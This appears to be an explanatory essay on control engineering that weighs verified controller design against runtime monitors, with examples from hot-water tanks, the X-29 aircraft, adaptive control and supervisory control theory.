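# Correct rules or monitored rules: how to design a controlled system

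## The choice between correct rules and monitored rules

A control system steers a machine or process toward a desired condition, such as water at a certain temperature or an aircraft at a certain height. Its designers can keep it from doing harm in two broad ways. They can get its rules right before it runs, by modelling the machine, specifying what it must do, and testing or proving that the rules achieve it. Or they can use simpler rules that they know are imperfect and add a monitor outside the controller that steps in when something goes wrong. Engineers of reactors and aircraft have argued over the balance for decades, and developers of AI models now face a version of the same question. A domestic hot-water tank illustrates the choice.

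### The parts of the system

One example is a 150-litre tank with an electric element inside it, called an immersion heater in Britain. Something has to control when the element is on.

One option is a timetable that a computer works out in advance from a model of the tank and forecasts of the household's use. *Optimal Water Heater Control in Smart Home Environments* (2016) computes heating schedules with dynamic programming, a method that finds the cheapest action for every state the tank could be in. The quality of these schedules depends heavily on the forecasts. The other option is a thermostat, which switches the element on when the water falls below one temperature and off when it rises above a slightly higher one. *Deadline-Aware, Energy-Efficient Control of Domestic Immersion Hot Water Heater* (2026) studies more advanced schedules but still treats the thermostat as the everyday baseline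 because it is "simple and robust". A robust controller works acceptably when the real tank differs from the designer's model. Either option can also have a thermal cut-out, a separate temperature switch that breaks the circuit if the water gets far too hot.

The plant is the thing being controlled, here the tank with its water and heating element. The controller is the part that chooses the plant's inputs by following rules, here the timetable or the thermostat. A specification states what the system must and must not do, for instance "keep the water at 60 °C". The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, divides industrial systems in much the same way, though it calls the plant the "process". It also separates open-loop control, which follows established settings, from closed-loop control, in which the output affects the input. A fixed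 timetable is open-loop, while a thermostat is closed-loop and can use feedback to cope with a cold night that no forecast included. Control theory works out exactly what such feedback can and cannot do.

The thermostat regulates the water temperature but has no way to correct a fault in itself. If its contacts stick together, the element stays on and the water boils. The cut-out handles that case. It is a monitor, meaning a part separate from the controller that observes the system and can raise an alarm or intervene. The correction is whatever follows the alarm, in this case cutting the power.

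With the power off, the tank is in a safe state, meaning that people can leave it that way without harm. *Control systems*, from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), includes this idea in its definition of a safety function, which is the ability to prevent a hazard or detect its onset, and then to end it, reach a safe state or reduce the consequences. Few safe states stay safe indefinitely, and a tank left off for days cools through the temperature range in which bacteria thrive. An aircraft in flight can't safely be switched off, so its designers need a backup controller, a simple and trusted controller that takes over when the monitor intervenes. The tank could have one too. If the timetable ran the element until the water passed 75 °C, and a switch then handed control to a plain thermostat, the tank would have a small Simplex architecture, the standard engineering pattern for pairing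 a complicated controller with a simple one.

British homes went for years without the cut-out. The trade magazine Building explained that older heaters had only a thermostat, with the plumbing as the safety back-up. Boiling water would vent into the cold-water cistern in the roof, and the occupant, acting as the monitor, would notice the cistern heating up. Mike Werrell, in a trade article on the standard that changed this, put the number of UK immersion heaters at 16 million. About a million a year needed replacing, and some 10,000 of those had failed with the thermostat contacts closed.

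Somebody usually did notice, but in January 2008 the Electrical Safety Council (2008) reported on the inquest into the death of a ten-month-old girl. A faulty thermostat had overheated the cistern, which collapsed and poured scalding water on her as she slept. The Council advised fitting a thermostat with a cut-out. HSE's *Scalding risk from domestic hot water systems* (2008) counted two strikingly similar fatal incidents in four years and put most of the blame on plastic cisterns that overhung their base boards. Both accounts can be right, since a stuck thermostat would probably have led only to a noisy tank and a repair bill if the cistern had been well supported.

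### Two senses of "correct"

"Correct" can mean that a program matches its specification or that the specification matches what people need. The tank shows how much these two kinds of correctness can differ.

*Legionella*, the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease, grows in warm water, so HSE tells building operators in *Hot and cold water systems* to store hot water at 60 °C or more. Setting the thermostat above 60 °C does not ensure that all the water in the tank gets that hot. In *Water Heater Type, Temperature Setting, Operational Conditions, and Insulation Affect Ecological Niches*, Roman, Martin and colleagues (2024) set both elements of an ordinary 151-litre electric tank to 66 °C, let it run for 45 hours, and lowered a probe from the top, taking a reading every 7.6 centimetres. The water at the bottom was at 43.2 °C, and roughly the lowest 13 litres were between 38 and 47 °C, the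 range in which *Legionella* grows fastest.

This happened without any fault in the heater, because hot water rises and a layer of cool water settles below the lowest element. An insulating blanket around the tank made almost no difference, but with fuller insulation no water stayed in the dangerous range, and a tank with a recirculating pump stayed above 55 °C. The experiment showed that some of the water was at temperatures that suit the bacterium, but not that the bacterium would grow there. The team had tried many times to establish it in the test systems and failed. Even so, an engineer could prove that the thermostat keeps to its setting and learn nothing about the temperature of the bottom 13 litres. The set temperature is a proxy objective, meaning the goal a system is given, which only approximates what its designers want.

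The people writing the specification also disagree on it. HSE's figure is 60 °C, but Roman and colleagues cite a US Environmental Protection Agency recommendation to stay below 49 °C. Hotter storage also increases the risk of scalding, so WaterSafe's *What temperature should hot water be stored at?* calls for mixing valves near outlets where someone might be scalded.

Some evidence suggests that bad specifications cause more trouble than programs that fail to meet them. HSE analysed 34 incidents involving control systems. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the primary cause was inadequate specification in 44% of them (about fifteen) and design and implementation in 15% (about five). HSE's *Out of control* (2003) repeated this analysis unchanged from 1995. The analysis was meant to show that people could have prevented obvious defects, so the percentages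 are not a failure rate for control systems in general.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use different words for the two senses. They reserve "correctness" for agreement with detailed requirements, and call a component "perfect" if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. Users care about perfection, which a correct program can lack.

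### Misses, false alarms and the monitor's own specification

A monitor can fail by not responding to a real danger (a miss) or by responding when there is no danger (a false alarm). Littlewood and Rushby call these Type 1 and Type 2 failures, respectively.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Electrical checks to domestic hot water immersion heaters* (2010) describes a case in which an immersion heater's built-in cut-out did not operate, and the cylinder overheated and came under pressure. The cylinder also had a pressure switch and a high-temperature thermostat, but both acted only on its other heat source, a coil, and were not connected to the immersion heater's circuit.

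Werrell warned that heat from a central-heating boiler can cause false alarms in one-shot cut-outs, which must be replaced once they trip. The household loses its hot water and has to pay for a new part. A higher trip temperature would make these false alarms rarer, but the cut-out would respond later when a thermostat really had stuck.

Choosing any trip point means writing a specification, because a monitor cannot detect danger without a statement of what counts as danger. The cut-out's specification is very short: the water must not exceed 98 °C. It leaves out electricity prices, bath times and everything else the timetable has to account for, because it covers only what must not happen. This narrow scope is the main reason to expect a monitor to be easier to get right than a controller.

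A monitor that checks the controller against the controller's own specification can't catch errors in that specification. For the water tank, such a monitor would compare the element's hours with the timetable, and it would pass a timetable that boils the water. Littlewood and Rushby argue that critical software usually satisfies its detailed requirements, and that the faults often lie in the requirements. They would take the properties to be monitored from the safety case, the documented argument that the whole system is safe. Their example is an Airbus A340 that lost two engines in 2005 because the tanks feeding them had run dry while other tanks still held plenty of fuel. A check on fuel distribution could have raised an alarm early in the flight.

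A small specification can still be wrong. O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the accident casebook *What Went Wrong?*, describes a low-pressure alarm on a water supply for firefighting. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but the alarm didn't sound because the water trapped in the line stayed under pressure. The alarm detected low pressure, as specified, but its designers had wanted to know whether water was available. Similarly, the 98 °C cut-out never trips when *Legionella* is breeding in the tank.

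### Three meanings of "supervisory control"

Much of the literature on this choice goes under the name "supervisory control", which three groups of people use for three different things.

In computer science and control theory, a supervisor is a program that forbids events. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed the framework in the 1980s. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) describes a plant that generates events and a supervisor that may disable some of them. The plant determines which of the remaining events occurs. Events that the supervisor can disable, such as the element switching on, are controllable. Others, such as someone opening a tap or the contacts welding shut, are uncontrollable. A supervisor can enforce a specification only if no uncontrollable event can turn a permitted history into a forbidden one. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing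 Under Partial Observation* (2026) adds that when the supervisor can observe only some events, the specification must also be observable. Roughly, this means that the supervisor never has to make different decisions after histories it cannot distinguish.

If the contacts can weld shut at any time and the supervisor has no other switch, it cannot guarantee "never boil" once it has let the element turn on. Reniers and Cai extend the theory so that a supervisor can also force certain events to happen before others, and a cut-out that opens the circuit before the water boils fits that version better. Despite its name, this kind of supervisor belongs largely with correct rules, because designers compute it in advance from a model of the plant. Its guarantees hold only to the extent that the model is accurate.

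Psychologists and human-factors engineers use "supervisor" to mean a person who oversees automation. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes operators who set a computer's initial conditions, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop. The operator plans, instructs, monitors, intervenes and learns, in a repeating cycle. The householder who programs the timetable, hears the cylinder bubbling and turns off the power is a supervisor in this sense.

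In industry, "supervisory" refers to plant-wide monitoring. NIST describes two common forms. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems collect readings from scattered sites, such as pipelines, and let operators control them from one centre. Distributed control systems use a supervisory loop to send set points to the local controllers in a single facility, such as a refinery. A landlord's control room that monitors a thousand tanks and adjusts their thermostats would qualify. The term describes a system's level in a hierarchy, and a system at that level may have no safety role.

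### The two positions

The main argument for correct rules is that an error removed before the system runs never hurts anybody. A proof can cover situations that no test has reached, whereas a monitor is limited to what its sensors report and often acts only after something has begun to go wrong. A monitor also adds false alarms and hardware that can break, and it doesn't remove the work of getting rules right. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) raises the question "who checks the checker?", and adding a second monitor to check the first raises the same question about the second. The standards body ASTM (2021) describes aviation's traditional approach as design-time assurance, which assesses the risk from the failure of each component to make sure that the aircraft meets its safety objectives. Littlewood and Rushby concede that a monitor is redundant if the safety case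 is sound.

The argument for monitored rules is that the safety case may be unsound, and nobody can tell by examining the safety case itself. Complete rules need a complete specification, and HSE found that the most common cause of failure lay in the specification. A monitor guards a few properties against violations from any cause, including causes no designer thought of. It also lets the controller change, so a household can recompute its timetable every night without anyone re-examining the cut-out. ASTM's standard sets out this approach as run-time assurance, which means keeping an unproven controller safe by checking it while it runs and overriding it if needed. The standard presents it for use instead of design-time assurance or alongside it. The monitor itself still has to be verified, but defenders of the approach argue that simple switching logic and preplanned backup actions are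 far easier to verify than the controller they guard. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) describes a trade-off between the work of developing the backup controller in advance and the work the main controller must do at run time to show that a move is safe before it leaves the region the backup can handle.

In practice, people combine the two kinds of rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Optimal Control of Hot Water Systems* (2018) describes a controller that learns from data and cut energy use by about 20% in real houses. The designers thought it prudent to keep a fixed rule for the periodic heating to 65 °C that kills *Legionella*, rather than let the controller manage it.

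Which way to lean in a given case depends on four quantities:

1. The cost of complete rules. A thermostat needs two temperatures. A timetable needs a model of heat loss and a forecast of the household's habits, and a specification that also covers bacteria and scalding needs knowledge that the heating engineer may not have.

2. The chance that the monitor fails together with the controller. A shared cause is a fault, sensor or mistaken assumption that defeats both at once. If the cut-out used the thermostat's sensor, one bad reading would disable the pair, so the British standard that Werrell describes requires the cut-out to have sensing and contacts that operate independently.

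3. The time available to correct. A 3-kilowatt element warms 150 litres by one degree in about three and a half minutes. A thermostat that sticks at 60 °C therefore leaves a little over two hours before the water reaches 98 °C, which is ample for a cheap mechanical switch and often enough for a person who is awake.

4. The harm done before correction. The cut-out prevents boiling, but during those two hours the taps run hotter and hotter, and water well below 98 °C can scald a child. A monitor that works exactly as designed can still act too late for whoever turns on the tap.

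## What control theory proves about models and feedback

Control theory answers part of this design question exactly. It shows how much designers gain by measuring the plant instead of relying on a model of it, and how much the plant's speed and instability reduce that gain.

### Planning ahead and correcting errors

A feedforward controller uses a model to set the plant's input in advance, as the timetable does for the hot-water tank. A feedback controller measures the output and acts on the error, the difference between the output and the value the designer wants (the reference).

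Suppose a heater has to keep a tank 40 °C above the temperature of its cupboard, and the rise in temperature is proportional to the power. A feedforward controller divides 40 by the plant's gain G, in degrees per watt, and applies that much power. If the mains voltage drops by 5%, the element gives out about 10% less heat and the tank settles about 4 degrees too cold. The controller doesn't correct the error, because it doesn't measure anything.

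A feedback controller could instead set the power to H times the error. If r is the reference and e the error, the output is GHe, so e = r − GHe. Writing L for the loop gain GH and solving for e gives

e = r / (1 + L).

The sensitivity of the loop is S = 1/(1 + L). Feedback multiplies the effect of outside disturbances by S, and does nearly the same to the effect of small changes in the plant. With L = 20, the tank settles at 20/21 of its target, which is 38.1 degrees warmer than the cupboard. A 10% loss of heat cuts L to 18, and the tank settles at 18/19 of its target, which is 37.9 degrees warmer. The output falls by about 0.5%, compared with 10% without feedback. Any other fault that cut the heat by a tenth would have the same small effect, even if the designer had not anticipated it.

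Feedforward is still useful because it can act before an error appears and can't make a stable plant unstable. Many controllers therefore use a model to respond to commands and feedback to deal with whatever the model left out.

Feedback can make a stable plant unstable because every real loop has some delay. The delay hardly matters for slow changes, but if the output oscillates fast enough, the correction arrives half a cycle late and pushes in the same direction as the error. If the loop gain L has a size of 1 at that frequency, then L equals −1, 1/(1 + L) is infinite, and the oscillation sustains itself. If the size is larger, the oscillation usually grows. So engineers make L large for slow changes and small for fast ones, and they measure how far it stays from −1. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop gain can change before the loop becomes unstable, and the phase margin is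 the extra lag the loop can take, in degrees of a cycle. Grauer's *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* gives typical flight-control requirements as a gain margin of 6 decibels, a factor of two, and a phase margin of 45 degrees.

### A controller that was optimal for the wrong plant

In the 1960s and early 1970s, many theorists paid little attention to these margins. They preferred linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, which computes the best controller for a given model. The method starts from a linear model of the plant, a penalty on squared errors and squared control effort, and a statistical description of the noise. The resulting controller estimates the plant's state from noisy measurements with a Kalman filter and multiplies the estimate by fixed gains. No other controller has a lower average penalty on that model.

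LQG control did badly in early trials on realistic problems. *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin* (Safonov and Fan, 1997) recounts a classified study in which a simulated Trident submarine with an LQG controller unexpectedly surfaced in moderately rough seas. A study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft also had disappointing results. However, theory shows that if the controller can measure the whole state directly, and so needs no Kalman filter, the optimal design always tolerates a halving of the gain, any increase in it, or 60 degrees of extra phase lag.

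In 1978 John Doyle showed that none of this protection is guaranteed once the Kalman filter is in the loop. His example plant has two states and one input. The control gain f grows as the designer penalises errors more heavily, and the filter gain d grows as the designer assumes more noise acting on the plant. Suppose the real actuator is m times as strong as in the model. The loop can be stable only if 1 + (1 − m)df is positive, so m must stay below 1 + 1/(df). With both gains at 10, an actuator just over 1% too strong makes the loop unstable. With both at 100, the limit is 0.01%. A second condition sets a lower limit on m, which also approaches 1 as the gains grow.

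In this example, heavier penalties and larger assumed noise both make the design more sensitive, although engineers at the time often thought of them as ways to reduce sensitivity.

The counterexample shows that optimality guarantees no margin, so engineers have to check the margin of each design. It doesn't show that LQG controllers are usually fragile. The proof of optimality was correct for the model, but it didn't cover a plant that differed from the model by a hundredth of a percent. This is the gap between the two senses of "correct" again, with the model in place of the specification.

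### Designing for a whole set of plants

Control theorists responded with robust control, which looks for one controller that provably works on every plant in a set of possible plants. The designer needs only a rough model and a trustworthy bound on its error.

Suppose the real plant is G(1 + Δ), where Δ is unknown but its size at each frequency is at most w. The bound w is normally small for slow changes, which engineers can model well, and large for fast ones. A signal leaving Δ returns to it multiplied by −T, where T = L/(1 + L). The small-gain theorem states that a loop made of two stable parts is stable if the product of their gains is below 1, because every signal then shrinks on each trip round the loop. Here, that means w times the size of T must be below 1 at every frequency. Safonov and Fan write that before 1975 most of the field regarded this theorem as "an exotic plaything for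 nonlinear system theorists".

Guarding against model error limits how much feedback can correct, because S and T always add up to 1. If the plant's response at some frequency might differ from the model's by 200%, then w is 2 and T must be smaller than a half. S must then be larger than a half, so feedback can't remove even half of the error at that frequency. Designers therefore have to give up much of the correction at frequencies where they are unsure how the plant behaves. Designing for too large a set of plants makes the controller sluggish, but if the set is too small, the real plant may lie outside it, and the guarantee no longer applies.

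The set also has to include errors that occur together. Engineers used to check a system with many loops by varying the gain of one loop at a time. Safonov and Fan credit Doyle with a simple example from 1979 showing that a system can have comfortable margins in each loop and still become unstable when small errors occur in several loops at once.

Robust control is a correct-rules approach, because designers complete the proof before the plant runs. Its rules are often cautious, and the proof is only as reliable as the bound w, which engineers estimate from their knowledge of the hardware.

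### Bode's limit on correction

Even a perfectly known plant limits how much feedback can do. Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, found the basic result for stable plants, and later work extended it to unstable ones. An unstable plant has at least one unstable pole, a number p such that a small error left alone grows like e^(pt), perhaps while oscillating. Bode's sensitivity integral is

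∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = π × (the sum of the real parts of the unstable poles),

where ω is frequency in radians per second and the integral runs from zero to infinity. It holds for any linear, time-invariant loop with one input and one output, as long as the closed loop is stable and the loop gain falls off faster than 1/ω at high frequencies. The sum includes any unstable poles in the controller. Theorists have extended the result to time delays and to systems with several loops. It doesn't apply as it stands to an on-off switch such as a thermostat.

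The logarithm of S is negative where feedback reduces errors and positive where feedback enlarges them. For a stable plant the right-hand side is zero, so the two areas cancel. If a controller cuts errors to a tenth at all frequencies up to 1 radian per second, the negative area is ln 10, or about 2.3, and the positive area at higher frequencies must be the same size. Spreading that area evenly between 1 and 11 radians per second enlarges errors there by 26%. Spreading it between 1 and 3 roughly triples them. For an unstable plant the total is positive, so the area where errors grow is larger than the area where they shrink.

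Stein devoted the first Bode Lecture of the IEEE Control Systems Society, *Respect the Unstable* (1989), to this integral. The printed version (Stein, 2003) compares a control designer to a ditch digger who can move dirt but never get rid of it. Stein disagreed with theorists who had called the limit harmless because a designer could spread the dirt in an arbitrarily thin layer over an infinite range of frequencies. A thin layer requires the loop to follow a precise shape over that whole range, but real hardware bends, lags and saturates, and above some frequency nobody can predict its response well enough. Stein called that frequency the available bandwidth, and the designer has to make all the trade-offs below it.

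This explains why a long broomstick is easier to balance on the hand than a short one. The unstable pole of a stick of length ℓ is √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration of gravity, so shorter sticks fall faster. A person can control movements up to about 2 cycles per second. By Stein's figures, the smallest achievable sensitivity rises steeply for sticks shorter than about a foot and a half.

### The X-29

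The X-29 was an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its designers made it unstable on purpose to reduce drag. Its lift acted ahead of its centre of gravity, so when the nose rose, the extra lift pushed it up further. In some subsonic flight conditions its unstable pole was at 6 radians per second, so a pitch error would have doubled about every 0.12 seconds. Stein compared flying it by hand to balancing a one-foot stick.

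Stein put the available bandwidth at 40 radians per second and assumed that the pilot needed good control up to 3. Suppose the sensitivity rises steadily up to 3, stays flat up to 40 and then returns to 1. Bode's integral fixes the height of the flat part at exp[(6π + 3)/40], or about 1.75. Feedback would therefore enlarge disturbances by about three-quarters over most of the usable range. The best phase margin that Stein could get from a realistic version of this shape was 35 degrees, short of the 45 that the military specification required. Several design teams had tried to find an acceptable controller with automatic design software. All had failed, and they had argued for years over what the others were doing wrong, although they could have found the reason with a short calculation.

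A system that misses its margin has less protection against surprises, but it won't necessarily have an accident. The X-29 flew under a special relaxation of the specification. It made 374 test flights, and Stein reports that it finished the programme without incident.

Grauer rechecked the calculation with detailed aircraft models and found that the figure of 40 was about right but the reasons for it were wrong. Stein had attributed it to fuselage bending and the computers' sampling rate. The fuselage actually began to flex at around 70 radians per second, and the real limit came from the actuators together with the control law. An engineer who initially had only the actuator data would probably have chosen 20, and the same formula would then have given a hopeless sensitivity of about 3. Grauer also applied the method to the X-59, a newer supersonic aircraft, and judged it useful for insight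 but too imprecise to guide design. When Grauer computed the integral for three versions of one X-29 control loop with very different sensitivity curves, the result each time was 9.5872, which is π times the unstable pole, as the theory predicts.

Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole. A monitor's backup controller controls the same plant through much the same actuators, so Bode's integral limits it too, however simple and trusted it is.

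Actuators also have limited strength and speed, and this gives every unstable plant a point of no return. Once the error is large enough, even full correction can't stop it from growing. Stein's most serious example is the Chernobyl reactor, which was unstable at low power because steam in its tubes strengthened the reaction, which made more steam. Stein estimated its unstable pole at 1.5 to 2 radians per second, much slower than the X-29's. When the power rose in the final test, the automatic controller drove in all its available rods at full speed, but they were too slow. The operators had earlier switched off two sets of automatic shutdown circuits. Stein argues that with those circuits working, there would have been time to shut the reactor down even quite late in the sequence. A supervisor that vetoes or switches has to act before the point of no return, which may come well before any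 visible harm.

### How simple a corrector can be

The X-29 carried both kinds of controller. The main one ran on three digital computers, and the backup had three analogue channels with very basic control laws. In Grauer's models at Mach 0.9, the backup has a peak sensitivity of 2.0, against 2.7 for the digital controller (lower is better), and almost the same phase margin. It tolerates a smaller loss of gain, about 39% against 54%. The backup used only pitch rate as feedback and presumably gave the pilot poorer handling, but on these measures it was roughly as robust as the digital controller.

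Two general results set a lower limit on how simple a corrector can be. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published the law of requisite variety in 1956, with the slogan "only variety can destroy variety". The law can be illustrated with a table that has a row for each possible disturbance, a column for each response the regulator can make, and an outcome in each cell. In this example, no outcome appears twice in the same column, so different disturbances lead to different outcomes if the response is the same. With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, each outcome can appear at most 3 times in the table, so even the best regulator is left with at least 4 different outcomes. It would need at least 12 responses to hold the outcome constant. Ashby (1958), in *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems*, related this law to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much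 noise a correction channel can remove from a message.

The law's apparent ban on simple monitors for complicated plants depends heavily on the assumption about columns. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an article from the Principia Cybernetica project, gives the counterexample of a bacterium that copes with a complex environment using only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. The cut-out on a hot-water tank also has only two responses, but it handles a stuck thermostat, a bad timetable and faults that nobody has listed, because the tank cools down in every case once the power is off. A safe state is in effect a column in which every cell is acceptable, and a plant that has one needs only a very simple corrector. An aircraft in flight has no safe state, so its backup controller needs enough different responses to fly it.

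The internal model principle concerns correctors that have to remove an error completely. With L = 20, the heater in the earlier example always settled 1.9 degrees short of its target, and a larger L would only shrink that error. A controller called an integrator removes it by raising the power while the tank is too cold and lowering it while the tank is too hot, so it can settle only when the error is zero. If the element then loses 10% of its heat, the integrator adds power until the error is zero again.

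Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the internal model principle in the 1970s. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, says informally that a good controller contains a model of the dynamics that generate the signals it has to track. An integrator with no input holds its value, so it is a model of a constant. To follow a sine wave exactly, a controller must contain an oscillator of the same frequency. For linear systems, feedback together with such a model is necessary and sufficient for tracking to stay perfect when the plant's parameters vary.

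The required model describes the outside signal and can be far simpler than a model of the plant. The integrator, for example, contains no information about the tank's volume or heat loss. The principle also applies only to perfect tracking. A thermostat that lets the water temperature drift within a band of a few degrees needs no internal model, and neither does a monitor that only has to keep the plant out of danger.

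Wonham's more abstract version covers any system that moves through a set of states by a fixed rule, but it requires strong assumptions. One is that the controller's next state depends only on its own present state while the whole system is in a "good" state. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanatory essay on the Alignment Forum, points out that the "model" in this theorem is a one-to-one match between the controller's states and the states the system stays in. That is much weaker than what people usually mean by a model of the world.

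### A supervisor that retunes the rule

Designers who don't know the plant well enough to choose the controller's gains can use adaptive control, which adds a second loop that measures the error and adjusts the gains during operation. This second loop is a kind of supervisor. By 1980 theorists had proved that the whole system would be stable under several such schemes. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, which determines how quickly its response falls off at high frequencies.

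Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested what happens when this assumption is slightly false. In their example, the designer models the plant as a simple lag with a time constant of one second. The simulated plant also has a pair of heavily damped modes, about fifteen times faster, of a kind designers routinely leave out. The controller's initial gains would keep this plant stable if they stayed fixed.

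They then had the system hold a constant output while a small sine wave disturbed the measurement. With the disturbance at 16.1 radians per second, the frequency at which the plant's lag reaches half a cycle, the oscillation grew until the system became unstable. At 8 radians per second, the output seemed to settle, but one of the gains kept drifting until the system became unstable. A constant disturbance also made the system unstable eventually.

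The cause is the rule that updates the gains, which multiplies the error by a measured signal and integrates the product. If both contain a sine wave of the same frequency, the product generally has a nonzero average, so the integral grows for as long as the disturbance lasts. The rule responds the same way whether a wrong gain or a disturbance caused the error, so it keeps changing a gain that didn't cause it. The simulated plant becomes unstable once the feedback gain, which starts at 0.65, passes about 17, whereas the designer's model, a simple lag, is stable at any feedback gain.

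The time to failure varies inversely with the square of the disturbance, so halving the disturbance quadruples the time to instability. A short laboratory test with little disturbance would therefore reveal no problem. Monitoring only the output would also show little until late, but monitoring the gains could give early warning.

Karl Åström, in a commentary printed with the paper, disagreed about the cause. A constant reference carries enough information to determine only one parameter, but this scheme adjusted two, so they could drift along a line of equally good values. He proposed making sure the input varies enough at the right frequencies, and stopping adaptation when it doesn't. Rohrs and colleagues accepted that richer inputs could help, but warned that the resulting tolerance of model error might be extremely small. The two explanations are compatible, because the drift requires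 both a disturbance to drive it and too little information to stop it. The paper recommends using the existing algorithms only with a safeguard, such as a switch to a backup controller known to be stable.

In a later experiment, an autopilot's fixed limits on the commands it would pass on served as a similar accidental safeguard. Xargay, Dobrokhodov and colleagues (2010), in *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*, added a conventional adaptive controller to the commercial autopilot of a small unmanned aircraft. They then inserted artificial dynamics that the controller's design didn't account for and that were harsher than those in the original counterexample. In simulations that included the flight hardware, the system followed slow turn commands well, but at 1 radian per second it suddenly commanded turn rates of up to 100 degrees per second in both directions for about twenty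 seconds. The team thought that without the autopilot's limits the aircraft would probably have been lost.

Standard modifications, such as keeping the gains within preset bounds, restored stability when tuned properly. The paper's preferred method passes the adaptive correction through a filter that removes its fast components, so the aircraft follows fast commands less closely. Both approaches limit how much or how fast the supervisor can change the rule.

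### The goal and the sensor

All of these results start from a reference that someone has chosen and an output that a sensor can measure. The set of good states is an input to the abstract internal model principle. Someone must also decide which outcomes in Ashby's table are acceptable.

The heater example shows how much feedback depends on accurate measurement. Suppose L is 20 and the sensor reads the temperature rise 10% too low. The tank now settles at 20/19 of its target instead of 20/21, which is 10.5% hotter. Feedback reduced the effect of a 10% fault in the plant to half a percent, but it does not reduce the effect of a 10% fault in the sensor. Raising L to 1,000 increases the error slightly, to 11%, and an integrator would hold the tank at the wrong temperature while the measured error was zero.

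The same happens when the sensor is accurate but measures the wrong thing, as with the electric tank whose lowest water stayed lukewarm. Margins and sensitivity figures would not reveal the problem, because they describe only how closely the measured output follows the reference. Some goals are also hard to write as a reference.

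## When a supervisor can keep an unproven controller safe

The rule "Never start the press while the guard is open" concerns the order of events and cannot be expressed as a reference temperature or height. In supervisory control theory, a supervisor forbids some of the plant's events, and the theory gives an exact test of whether any supervisor can enforce such a rule. Engineers later applied much the same idea to vehicles and other plants that move continuously, and used it to run controllers that nobody has proved safe.

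### Forbidding events

In 1987 Ramadge and Wonham, in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, reduced the search for a supervisor to a question about sets of histories. A history is a finite list of events in the order they happened. Let L be the set of all histories the plant can produce, and let K be the set of histories the specification permits. If K contains a history, it also contains every beginning of that history. A supervisor that holds the plant to exactly K exists if K isn't empty and

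KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K,

where Σᵤ is the set of uncontrollable events. In words, no uncontrollable event that the plant could produce may turn a permitted history into a forbidden one. If K fails this test, no such supervisor exists.

*The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, a 1989 survey by Ramadge and Wonham, gives the example of a machine with three states: idle, working and down. Starting takes it from idle to working, and finishing takes it back. A breakdown takes it from working to down, and a repair makes it idle again. A supervisor can prevent a start but not a breakdown. Suppose the specification is that the machine must never be down. It permits the history "start" but forbids "start, break down", which can still happen. The specification therefore fails the test, and the supervisor can enforce it only by keeping the machine idle for ever.

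Other specifications fail the test but still allow useful work. Suppose the machine never breaks down, and it drops each finished part into a tray that holds only one. A worker empties the tray at unpredictable times. The machine must never drop a part into a full tray, and the supervisor can't delay a part's completion or hurry the worker.

| Machine | Tray | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|
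| Idle | Empty | Allows a start |
| Working | Empty | Nothing, since it can't prevent the finish |
| Idle | Full | Disables the start until the worker empties the tray |
| Working | Full | Never lets the system get here |

When the machine is working and the tray is full, the tray has not overflowed yet, but the machine might finish next and overflow it, and the supervisor can no longer stop that. The supervisor therefore has to act one step earlier, by preventing the machine from starting.

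This is the least restrictive supervisor for the tray, because any supervisor that allowed more would risk an overflow. In this theory, a unique least restrictive solution always exists, though in the worst case it allows nothing. If two sets of histories both pass the test, so does their union, because each history in the union belongs to one of the two sets and an uncontrollable event can't take it out of that set. The union of all the sets that pass is therefore the largest set that passes. A computer can find it by repeatedly deleting whatever an uncontrollable event could turn into a violation. With m states in the plant and n in the specification, this takes at most mn rounds.

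The difficulty is that m can be very large. Ten machines with three states each have 59,049 combined states, and twenty have about 3.5 billion. Sensors that miss events make the problem harder. Tsitsiklis (1987) showed in *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems* that the problem is easy when the supervisor observes every event but intractable in general when it doesn't.

The supervisor can be very small. In another example from the survey, a cat and a mouse live in a maze of five rooms with one-way doors, which gives 25 combinations of positions. They must never meet, and both must always be able to get back to where they started. A supervisor with two states can ensure this by shutting one animal in its room when the other leaves.

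The requirement that the animals be able to return rules out supervisors that maintain safety by trapping an animal permanently, and it becomes harder to meet as designers add supervisors. Ramadge and Wonham show that two supervisors that each leave a plant able to finish its work can jam it when they run together. One might prevent a press from powering up until the guard closes, while the other prevents the guard from closing until the press has power.

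A supervisor that can force events, as in Golaszewski and Ramadge's *Control of Discrete Event Processes with Forced Events*, needs to forbid fewer of them. If the supervisor in the tray example could force the worker to empty the tray before the machine finished, it could safely let the machine start with the tray full.

### What a monitor can enforce from a single run

Computer security has a similar result. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers a monitor that observes each step a program is about to take and halts the program if the step would break a policy. The monitor has no access to the program's code, so it can't determine what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

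Schneider proves that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which have the form "nothing bad happens". Every violation of a safety property shows up after a finite number of steps, and nothing later can undo it. For example, a monitor can enforce "send no message after reading a file" with only two states, one for before the first file is read and one for after.

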